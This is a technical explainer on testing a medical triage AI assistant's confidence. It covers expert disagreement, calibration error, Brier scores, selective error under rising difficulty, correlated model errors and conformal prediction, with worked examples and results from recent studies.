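An assistant's answers should reflect the range of expert opinion. If it answers with certainty when doctors disagree, it gives patients a false idea of how settled the advice is. An assistant that can predict such disagreement could warn the patient or pass the message to a nurse.

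But an assistant that matched the panel's split would send three of every five patients with the swollen calf to the emergency department and tell the other two to see a doctor within 48 hours. Patients with identical messages would get different advice by chance. No doctor on the panel works like this, since each gave one answer, presumably for a reason. The assistant would also copy the panel's slips and the habits of whoever happened to be on it.

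Elangovan and colleagues add that scores for matching the spread have the same weakness as majority-vote scores. For example, in the swollen calf case, an assistant that tosses a fair coin between the two levels has a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 from the panel, while one that always gives the majority answer has a distance of 0.4.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, take the opposite approach when building automated judges of AI answers about the news. When reasonable experts disagree at a deep level, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary, so that the automated judge has one label to learn. This suits an organization that wants to apply a single standard, but the label no longer shows that some experts disagreed.

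A triage assistant should preferably give one defensible answer, along with a note that doctors disagree and what their disagreement depends on. The tester can score these parts separately.

The advice passes if it falls on a level that a reasonable share of the panel chose, say two doctors out of five. Linzmayer and colleagues used a similar approach for 170 consensus cases in which the panel's combined label covered two neighboring levels. The models chose one of the two acceptable levels 74% to 91% of the time. When they did, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the more urgent level in 75% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 37%. Both tendencies are defensible, so the hospital should decide before the test which one it prefers.

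The tester can score the statement that doctors differ by asking the assistant what share of emergency doctors would choose each level and comparing its estimate with the votes. The Wasserstein distance suits this comparison because it rewards knowledge of the disagreement without rewarding random advice. Five votes give only a rough idea of the true shares, so the tester should average the distance over many cases.

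Some evidence suggests that a model can also explain what the disagreement depends on. Linzmayer and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the contested cases with the panel's ratings and asked it to choose a level and name the question that divided the physicians. An emergency physician from outside the panel then reviewed 20 of the most divided cases. The reviewer agreed with the model's level in 10, but rated its account of the disagreement at least 4 out of 5 in all 20. In one case, a patient had walked through a doorway near a bat. The reviewer and the model agreed that the choice depended on whether the bat could have touched the patient's skin, but the reviewer chose home care and the model chose the emergency department.

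However, GPT-5.4 had seen the panel's ratings, which a deployed assistant would not have. The ratings may also mislead. When the researchers attached invented disagreement to 20 clear emergencies, the model chose a less urgent level for six of them, and home care for one. A model also may not use a middle option when it has one. *OpenMTB-Audit* gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a label for treatments that the evidence supports but that an oncologist should review. Depending on the prompt, the models missed 83% to 100% of the cases where the label applied. Those models are old, but the test is easy to repeat on a new one.

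The hospital should also test the wording on patients. Someone with a swollen calf who reads that "some doctors would wait until tomorrow" may take it as permission to stay at home, so the assistant should begin with the advice to go to the emergency department.

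## What a model's confidence means and how it is measured

An AI assistant may advise a patient with a swollen calf to go to the emergency department and report 90% confidence in that advice. Before a nurse can use that number, the hospital has to find out how the assistant produced it and how often answers marked 90% are right. If doctors disagree about the case, the hospital also has to decide what the number refers to.

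### Five sources of a confidence figure

| Source | How a tester gets it | Available through an interface? |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier's output score | Read it from the last step of the calculation | Only if the vendor returns it |
| Probability of a language model's own words | Read the probability of each word in the answer | For some models, often only for the likeliest words |
| Stated percentage | Ask the model for one | Yes |
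| Agreement among repeated answers | Ask the same question many times and count matches | Yes, but every repeat costs time and money |
| Hedging or refusal | Have people or a classifier interpret the wording | Yes |

A classifier computes a raw score z for each possible answer, then usually converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The results look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the classifier is right. Some vendors sell "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*.

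A language model gives a probability to each word as it writes. Multiplying these together penalizes long answers, since ten words at 90% each come to 35%. Testers therefore often take the geometric mean, here 90%, or use only the probabilities of the words in the final answer, as Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) explain in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. Either way, the number depends on the wording. "Go to the ER" and "go to the emergency room" split the probability between them although they are the same advice. Written reasoning also distorts the number. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once a model has written that the answer should be C, the probability of a final "C" is biased, because the model is largely repeating itself. They could also get probabilities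 for only the five most likely words from GPT-4o's interface, and none from o3's.

A stated percentage is the easiest measure of confidence to get, but the model produces it the same way it produces any other text. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give close to the maximum more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model will solve the problem, from confidence afterwards, which estimates whether the answer it gave is right. The triage assistant could reasonably give 60% on first reading a message and 95% after working through it.

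Agreement is the chance that a fresh answer to the same question will match the first. If the first reply recommends the emergency department and 17 of 20 further replies do too, the estimate is 85%. Zollo and colleagues found that agreement tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of open models and question sets, but it is not the probability that an answer is right, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Comparing answers from different models can help identify such errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, among a model's most consistent answers, other models disagreed more with the wrong ones than with the right ones.

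Generating twenty extra replies to every message would take a lot of computation. Zollo and colleagues instead generate two answers to each of many practice questions, record whether the two match, and fit a curve that predicts the chance of a match from a score that is easier to compute, such as the word probabilities. Once deployed, the model then needs to generate only one answer per question. The method needs no reference labels, but it can't correct for cases in which the model gives matching answers that are wrong.

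To measure hedging, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) prompted models to include an expression of certainty or doubt in each answer. Three people per language judged how certain the answers sounded, and the researchers trained a classifier on these judgments.

Refusals are harder to interpret because they evidently depend on much more than how sure the model is. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 the same 500 Reddit comments through two interfaces and asked for each writer's username. Through the ordinary programming interface, the model declined 77 times, mostly citing the harm of naming the wrong person, and said 126 times that it couldn't identify the writer. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it declined 443 times and said 23 times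 that it couldn't identify the writer.

Testers can't just drop refusals, because that favors models that refuse the hardest questions. In a test with four choices per question, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

A system is calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a share p of the answers at that level is right:

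P(right | confidence = p) = p

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Say the assistant gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right:

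ECE = ½ × |0.80 − 0.90| + ½ × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81, so confident mistakes are costly. For the same 200 answers:

Brier = (80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81 + 60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36) / 200 = 0.205

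Lower is better for both measures. If the assistant had stated 80% confidence instead of 90% on the first hundred answers, the calibration error would be zero and the Brier score would be 0.200. Almost all of the actual Brier score therefore comes from the assistant's inability to tell which answers are wrong, rather than from the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy.

The calibration error depends on the choice of bins. Suppose that 70 of the answers at 60% had been right. The assistant would then be 10 points too cautious in that group and 10 points too confident in the other, for an error of 0.10. If a tester put all 200 answers in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 75%, for an error of zero.

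Narrow bins can instead make a well-calibrated system look bad, because each bin holds few answers. If a bin holds only ten answers at 80% confidence, the share that are correct will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average by chance, even if the system is perfectly calibrated. A calibration error computed from 100 cases in ten bins can therefore look high by chance, so a hospital should ask a vendor how many cases were in each bin.

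### A model that always gives 70%

An assistant that attaches 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero. But a nurse with time to check ten answers would have no idea which ten to pick. Now compare a second assistant, which gives 90% on half its answers and 50% on the other half, and is right at exactly those rates:

| | Always 70% | Half at 90%, half at 50% |
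|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Area under the curve | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The area under the curve, used earlier for the sepsis alarm, is here the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. The Brier score reflects ranking, calibration and accuracy together.

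The reverse also occurs, where a model's confidence ranks problems usefully but is very poorly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers removed those that were already settled or lacked a clear or faithful statement, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

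Even so, the area under the curve was 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance of settling, and 5 of the other 70. This ranking result is imprecise because it rests on only nine successes. The design also exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat, because the model used its own forecasts to choose the problems, so it was more likely to include those whose difficulty it had underestimated.

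Poor calibration is often easier to repair than a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1's word probabilities averaged 97% over 554 decisions, of which 53% were right. A single adjustment to the scale lowered the average to 53% and the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.16, while the area under the curve barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.62. The assistant that always reports 70% needs a different source of confidence, because no such adjustment can show which of its answers are doubtful.

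### Eleven models on easy and hard questions

In May 2026 Michael and colleagues published a preregistered study, meaning they had committed to their analysis plan in advance. It covered 11 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and 79% of their answers were right.

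That nine-point gap hides large differences between the six question sets. Averaged over the 11 models, the results were:

| Question set | Stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 91% | 96% |
| Reading comprehension from the SAT | 82% | 94% |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| Logic puzzles from the law-school admission test | 84% | 59% |
| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% |
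| Predicting a person's age at death | 61% | 53% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people. But these sets differ in much more than difficulty, and the researchers had not originally planned to compare them. They therefore built the last set, LifeEval, to vary difficulty alone. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability.

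On the hardest version, within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than the real probability did. One possible explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. Some models may have memorized the life tables, but the pattern remained among answers that showed no sign of this.

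What counts as hard depends on the model. On the same logic puzzles, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time and its average confidence was 86%, while o3 was right 97% of the time and its average confidence was 82%. On LifeEval, reasoning models' confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

The study kept only questions that every model had answered in the required format, which reduced the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. It also excluded 54 answers in which a model hedged with a phrase such as "maybe". The results therefore provide little evidence about misformatted or hedged replies, which a hospital would also have to handle.

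### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Some of their successors are far better calibrated, at least on some tasks. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was 0.1 points above its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points below. Llama 4 Maverick, an older model, was 29 points overconfident.

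The most recent figures come from Desai and colleagues, who asked models in November to name the author of a text without any list of candidates:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Right | Wrong at 80% confidence or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% | 3.3% |
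| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |

The last column is a share of all answers. Both Claude models were underconfident even though the task is very hard, so the hard-easy effect does not always hold. Fable 5.2's confidence is also informative, since it was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of 25% or more.

Other tests from the same autumn are less encouraging. Liu and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol to check texts for five kinds of invented or inconsistent content. Its confidence was 16 points too high on average, and 69% of its mistakes came with a confidence of at least 90%. Four of the five decision models were overconfident by only 4 to 12 points, and the fifth, GPT-6 Luna, by 18.

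In these results, calibration depends on the task as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost exactly calibrated on portraits, while its Ultra version was about 51 points too confident about the conjectures, although it had to forecast those results before trying. Among the decision models that Liu and colleagues tested, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model only 15%. The layout of the evidence can also matter. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a 2026 audit of question-answering agents, found that Claude Fable 5's answers at 90% confidence or more were right 95% of the time with clean evidence and 89% when the evidence was buried, while its average confidence in that range fell by only one point. A hospital therefore has to measure calibration on its own messages, in the form the assistant will receive them.

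Accuracy alone doesn't show how reliable a model's confidence is. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of 200 questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105, so the volunteer's confidence must have been a better guide to which answers were wrong. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

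### When experts split 60 to 40

All these measures need a right answer to compare with. Suppose that 60% of all emergency doctors would send the patient with the swollen calf to the emergency department, that the other 40% would choose a visit within 48 hours, and that 15% of such patients have a blood clot. An assistant that knew all this and recommended the emergency department could correctly give any of four numbers:

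| What the confidence is about | Right number |
|---|---|
| The next doctor would give the same advice | 60% |
| Most of a random panel of five would | 68% |
| Most emergency doctors would | 100% |
| The patient has a clot | 15% |

When five doctors split 3–2, a confidence of 60% in the majority answer is right only if the tester compares the assistant with one doctor at a time. The Brier score, on which lower is better, can reward this. Averaged over the five votes, a confidence of 60% scores 0.24, 90% scores 0.33 and 100% scores 0.40.

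A model's confidence in a fact can differ greatly from its confidence that a panel would agree on what to do. If a patient has a 5% chance of a heart attack, every doctor on the panel may still send them to the emergency department. The assistant should then have very high confidence in that advice, even though its confidence in the diagnosis is low.

Uncertainty can also be divided by what would reduce it. *Confidence over Time* (2026) gives the standard definitions. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in a model's knowledge that more training data could fill. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the task itself and would remain even for a perfect model with unlimited training data. In a clinic, though, asking the patient a question or doing a scan can remove some uncertainty that no amount of training would.

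Consider three messages on which the assistant gives 60%:

- **The swollen calf:** doctors know the relevant facts and still divide 60 to 40. The assistant should give its advice and mention the disagreement.
- **"My leg has felt odd since the flight":** every doctor would choose the emergency department if the leg is swollen and a later visit if it isn't, and the chance of swelling is 60%. The assistant should ask.
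- **A message in an unfamiliar dialect:** any local nurse would know the answer, but the assistant is unsure what the patient means. It should pass the message on.

The number is the same each time and the right response is different, so a single figure can't tell a nurse what to do.

Current systems don't reliably signal when experts disagree. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared eight image models with human annotators. On pictures that divided the annotators, the models gave conflicting answers only 21.6% of the time in one collection and 53.5% in another. The paper attributes this to ordinary training, which uses one label per picture and so gives a model no information about which labels people disputed.

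Language models' confidence partly reflects disagreement among people. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three small models scored educational assessments that people had also scored. Claude Haiku's average confidence was 91% where the human scorers were unanimous and 83% where they split. Gemini Lite's fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) estimates ambiguity and the model's own confidence separately. It measures ambiguity by how much human grades vary among similar student answers, and estimates the model's confidence from its stated percentages, the score of its chosen label and its repeated answers. It then trains a classifier to combine the two into one score. This may help predict which grades are wrong, but the combined score doesn't show whether the doubt comes from ambiguity or from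 the model.

A hospital would do better to ask the assistant separately for the share of doctors who would give the same advice, the chance that the patient has a dangerous condition, and the missing fact most likely to change the advice. It can check the estimated chance of a dangerous condition against later diagnoses.

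## Finding where confidence stops being reliable

Once a hospital has measured calibration on its own messages, it knows how far to trust an answer marked 90% confident on similar messages. The same score may not be as reliable when messages are messier or come from a new clinic. The hospital can find where the scores stop being useful by gradually making its test cases harder and counting the assistant's high-confidence mistakes at each step.

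### Coverage and selective error

Suppose the assistant answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold t, and passes the other messages to a nurse. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective error is the error rate among those cases:

coverage(t) = cases answered / all cases

selective error(t) = wrong answers / cases answered

Say the hospital tests the assistant on 400 messages with a few typing errors in each:

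| Threshold | Answered | Coverage | Wrong | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100% | 20 | 5.0% |
| 80% | 384 | 96% | 12 | 3.1% |
| 90% | 360 | 90% | 6 | 1.7% |
| 99% | 200 | 50% | 5 | 2.5% |

These results form a curve when selective error is plotted against coverage. At the right-hand end, the assistant answers everything, so its selective error equals its overall error rate. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, which moves the result left along the curve. As coverage shrinks, selective error falls if the assistant's confidence is a good guide, because the assistant drops a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, and stays flat if its confidence carries no information.

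In this example the curve falls and then rises again, because five of the six errors above 90% came with at least 99% confidence. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) point out in *Unanimously Wrong* that accepting more answers can lower the selective error, so a stricter threshold is not always safer. It may also improve accuracy very little. Zollo and colleagues had small reasoning models decline the questions on which they stated the lowest confidence, and accuracy on the rest levelled off once the models had declined about half.

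The breakdown point is the condition, or level of difficulty, at which selective error exceeds the rate the hospital tolerates.

### A search along rising severity

The hospital now prepares 400 messages at each of four levels of typing errors and has a doctor check that the right advice is still clear. Before the test, it sets the threshold at 90% and the maximum acceptable selective error at 5%.

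| Level | Answered | Coverage | Confident errors | Selective error | 95% bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 90% | 6 | 1.7% | at most 3.3% |
| 2 | 330 | 82.5% | 9 | 2.7% | at most 4.7% |
| 3 | 300 | 75% | 24 | 8.0% | at least 5.6% |
| 4 | 270 | 67.5% | 45 | 16.7% | at least 13.0% |

The statistical bounds work like the rule of three, but also apply when some answers are wrong. At level 2, the highest true error rate compatible with nine errors in 330 answers is 4.7%, which is within the tolerated 5%. At level 3, the lowest true error rate compatible with 24 errors in 300 answers is 5.6%, which is above the tolerated rate. The breakdown point therefore lies between levels 2 and 3, and the hospital can narrow it down by preparing a level in between.

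Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the hospital can be at least 90% certain that both hold. To be 95% certain of both, it would have to calculate each at 97.5% confidence. The upper bound for level 2 would then be 5.1%, just over the limit, and the hospital would need around 90 more level 2 messages to bring it back under.

By level 3, the error rate among the messages the assistant still answered had nearly tripled. Coverage alone would not have revealed this, because it fell by 7.5 points at every step, including the one from level 2 to level 3. A tester who tracked only coverage might even have found the results reassuring, since an assistant should decline more messages as they become harder to read.

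The 8% error rate at level 3 means the confidence threshold is too low for a hospital that tolerates 5%. The assistant may still be well calibrated at that level, because well-calibrated answers at 90% confidence are wrong one time in ten. At level 4, even the lower bound on the error rate is above 10%, so the assistant is overconfident.

Before giving up on level 3, the hospital can plot that level's selective error at every threshold. If the error drops well below 5% at a threshold of 97%, a stricter rule may be enough. If the curve is flat, no threshold will help.

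Trying many thresholds on the same data makes a lucky result more likely. An assistant with a true selective error of exactly 5% would make nine or fewer mistakes in 330 answers about 3% of the time. Nine mistakes would therefore be reasonable evidence that the true error is below 5%, if the hospital fixed the threshold in advance. Wang and colleagues divide the permitted chance of a false result by the number of thresholds tried. With ten thresholds, each would have to pass at 0.5%, so this result would fail at about 3%.

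### Groups of confident errors

Typing errors come in degrees, but many other causes of failure don't. For instance, there is no severity scale between a patient who writes in person and a daughter who writes for her mother. In such cases the hospital can start from the mistakes:

1. Collect every confident error from the tests so far.
2. Cluster the errors by similarity. A nurse can sort a few dozen by reading them. For thousands, software can convert each message into a list of numbers, with similar messages getting similar lists, and then look for clumps.
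3. Describe each cluster in words that someone who has not seen the assistant's answers could apply, such as "a relative describes the patient's symptoms."
4. Apply the description to all the tested messages and compare selective error inside and outside the group.
5. Draw fresh messages that fit the description, and test the assistant on those.

Step 4 is necessary because a cluster may only reflect how common a kind of message is. Suppose relatives wrote 20 of the 80 messages that the assistant answered confidently but wrongly. If they also wrote a quarter of all the messages it answered, their messages are no riskier than anyone else's.

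Step 5 guards against groups that look unreliable only by chance. Suppose the assistant's selective error is 2% on every kind of message, and the hospital checks 200 possible groups with 50 confident answers in each. The chance of four or more errors in any one group is about 1.8%, so three or four groups will probably show an error rate of at least 8%. On fresh messages, the error rates in these groups will mostly fall back to about 2%.

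If the assistant then makes 16 mistakes in 200 fresh confident answers about relatives' messages, the lower bound on the group's error rate is about 5.1%, and the hospital has found a real breakdown. If the hospital checks five groups on fresh messages, it should apply the same correction as for thresholds and test each group at the 1% significance level instead of 5%. The 16 mistakes would then not be enough to show a breakdown, and the hospital would need more messages.

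Some groups, such as the sets of X-rays that OODSelect picked out, can't be described. Without a description, the hospital can't draw new cases to confirm a group, and nobody can tell whether the next patient belongs to it.

### Calibration under shift, from 2019 to 2026

The search above tests one system on one kind of difficulty. Larger studies have examined which methods of estimating confidence stay reliable when the data changes.

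The classic study is by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained networks on clean data and tested them on increasingly altered images, text and advertising records. For the images they used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities. One of the methods they compared, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a single number, which the developer chooses so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar data. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, here ten, that start from different random settings. The table gives the expected calibration error over all the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10:

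| | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling did best at the lower quartile but fell behind the ensemble at the median and above. On the advertising records, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Ensembles performed best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit, but they too got worse as the shift grew. In a test on bacterial DNA that mixed 10 known classes with 60 unknown ones, even the best method was right on less than 65% of the sequences to which it gave at least 90% confidence.

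Tests from 2026 show the same weakness in language models. In the method by Zollo and colleagues described earlier, a curve fitted on practice questions converts a model's word probabilities into a better estimate of confidence. A second version first learns a new score from the model's internal state. The researchers fitted both versions on some languages or question sets and tested them on others. The table gives the average calibration error:

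| Test questions | Raw word probabilities | Recalibrated probabilities | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, same set | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| Math, different set | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Math, different languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| General questions, same set | 0.293 | 0.094 | 0.119 |
| General questions, different set | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

Raw probabilities hardly changed between question sets, because nobody had adjusted them to fit particular questions. Recalibration more than halved the error on familiar math but increased it on unfamiliar math. The learned score lost less reliability on unfamiliar math. The most stable method was to generate 100 further answers and count how many matched the first, which had an error of 0.037 on familiar math and 0.035 on unfamiliar math. However, few hospitals would pay for 100 extra answers to every message.

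Training a model to state its confidence has similar limits. Finlay and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on math problems, and rewarded it for accurate confidence both before and after reasoning. They compared it with a model that earned rewards only for right answers:

| Test questions | Rewarded for right answers only | Also rewarded for accurate confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.211 | 0.028 |
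| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.317 | 0.082 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.609 | 0.093 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 0.789 | 0.296 |

The training reduced the error everywhere, but it was still about three times as high on trivia and science as on math, and ten times as high on obscure facts. The models got only about 5% of the obscure facts right, so they were badly overconfident where a warning would have been most useful. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters and trained with rewards for right answers only, had an error of 0.942 on the obscure facts, which implies an average confidence of about 99%.

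The size of the shift makes a large difference to calibration. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, trained Llama 3 8B on easy science questions, where its calibration error was 6.5%. The error was 6.7% on another set of science questions, 18.3% on harder ones and 25.4% on common-sense questions. Their method, which keeps a model's predictions close to those of an earlier, less overconfident stage of its training, reduced the four figures to 1.7%, 2.5%, 9.3% and 12.5%. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method had a lower calibration error than most alternatives at every level of corruption.

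All these language models are small, and the largest current models may do better. But in the audit described earlier, Claude Fable 5's confidence barely fell when buried evidence made its answers less accurate, so size alone evidently does not solve the problem. A hospital that adjusts an assistant's confidence using messages from one clinic should check the adjustment at the next clinic before relying on it there, and probably redo it.

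### Testing a warning signal

The hospital wants a signal that warns it when the assistant is confident but its answer is unreliable. It can test any such signal on the third level of the search, where it already knows which 24 confident answers were wrong.

Suppose a signal flags 15 of these 24 wrong answers and 30 of the 276 right ones. If nurses take over the flagged messages, the assistant answers the remaining 255 and gets 9 wrong. Selective error falls from 8.0% to 3.5%, and coverage from 75% to 64%. The upper bound on the error rate is still 6.1%, so the hospital would need more cases before relying on the signal. It should also test the signal on other kinds of difficulty, because the three best-known types of signal fail in different ways.

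### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

An unfamiliarity score measures how different an input is from the training data. The developer usually sets the cutoff so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then checks how many unfamiliar ones pass too. If 10,000 familiar messages arrive in a month, this cutoff will falsely flag about 500 of them.

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 70% of the training images, waterbirds appeared against water and landbirds against land. They then tested the network on pictures without birds. A standard score for detecting unfamiliar inputs missed 37% of plainly different pictures, such as house numbers, and 74% of pictures of empty water or land. The network classified 94%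 of the empty water scenes as waterbirds.

The researchers compared five scores. The two that used the network's internal features let through less than 1% of the plainly different pictures but 58% and 69% of the empty landscapes. A vendor who tested only with house numbers could truthfully report near-perfect detection. For the collapsed-lung software, the equivalent of an empty landscape is an X-ray with a chest tube and no collapsed lung. A hospital testing an unfamiliarity score should include such images.

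Unfamiliar pictures are still difficult to detect when they come from collections similar to those used in training. In October 2026, Xie and colleagues took networks trained in six ways and tested them with small photographs from collections the networks had not seen. Between 56% and 81% of these photographs went undetected, depending on the training method and the collections.

No score of this kind can detect concept shift, because the messages look as familiar as they did before.

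Tests that compare whole batches of old and new data have a related weakness. In eight business prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic, standard detectors reported a shift every time, but the strength of their signal had almost no relation to how badly each model failed (Lee, 2026, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*).

### Models that are wrong together

Different models' mistakes are not independent, so a hospital that runs several models and trusts the answers on which they agree may accept more wrong answers than it expects. If the mistakes were independent, three models that are each wrong on 10% of messages would all be wrong on only one message in 1,000.

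*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their designs and makers differed. Using the three most accurate models is therefore not a good way to get three independent opinions.

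*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reported a stronger effect. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote may explain part of that gap. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which model was right.

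Repeated answers from a single model can also be unanimous and wrong. Wang and colleagues, also in October 2026, had Qwen3-8B answer each medical exam question eight times. On 746 questions, all eight answers agreed at the first attempt, and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Counting votes cannot separate the right unanimous answers from the wrong ones, because the count is the same for both.

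Disagreement among the eight answers was still a useful sign of error. When the answers differed, the system looked up medical documents and tried again, for up to eight rounds. The error rate rose from 13.4% when the answers agreed at once to 58.2% when they agreed in the fourth round. A hospital can reasonably involve a nurse when the answers differ, as long as it does not assume that an answer is correct because all eight agree.

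Wang and colleagues checked unanimous answers by searching for evidence against each one and asking the model again. Across three question sets, 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Even so, at least 73% of the wrong answers in each set did not change.

The researchers combined this check with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported one another. On the exam questions, the combined score let the system answer 55% of the unanimous cases with a guaranteed error rate of at most 15%. The observed rate was 9.0%. Without extra data, they could not guarantee a rate of 10%, or the 5% required in the triage example. They used a model with 8 billion parameters, and the method might do better with a stronger one.

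### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, built so that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate. Papers call this rate "coverage," although it is not the share of cases a system answers. "Capture rate" avoids the confusion. For a target of 90%, so that the permitted miss rate α is 10%, the usual procedure is:

1. Take n labelled cases that played no part in training, say 199.
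2. For each, record the probability the system gave to the right answer.
3. Sort these probabilities from lowest to highest and take the one in position α(n + 1), rounded down. Here that is the 20th. Call it τ.
4. For a new case, put every answer with a probability of at least τ into the set.

Suppose τ is 0.15. For the patient with the swollen calf, the assistant gives 62% to the emergency department, 30% to a visit within 48 hours, 6% to a visit within weeks and 2% to home care. The set then contains the emergency department and the visit within 48 hours. A set with one answer suggests that the case is clear, and a larger set is a warning that it may not be.

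As Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, explain, the guarantee is

P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

whatever the system and however bad its probabilities are. A poor system simply produces larger sets. The guarantee needs only one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the new case could equally well have been any of the 199 old ones. If so, the probability the system gives to its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It falls below τ only if it takes one of the lowest 20 places, which has a 10% chance.

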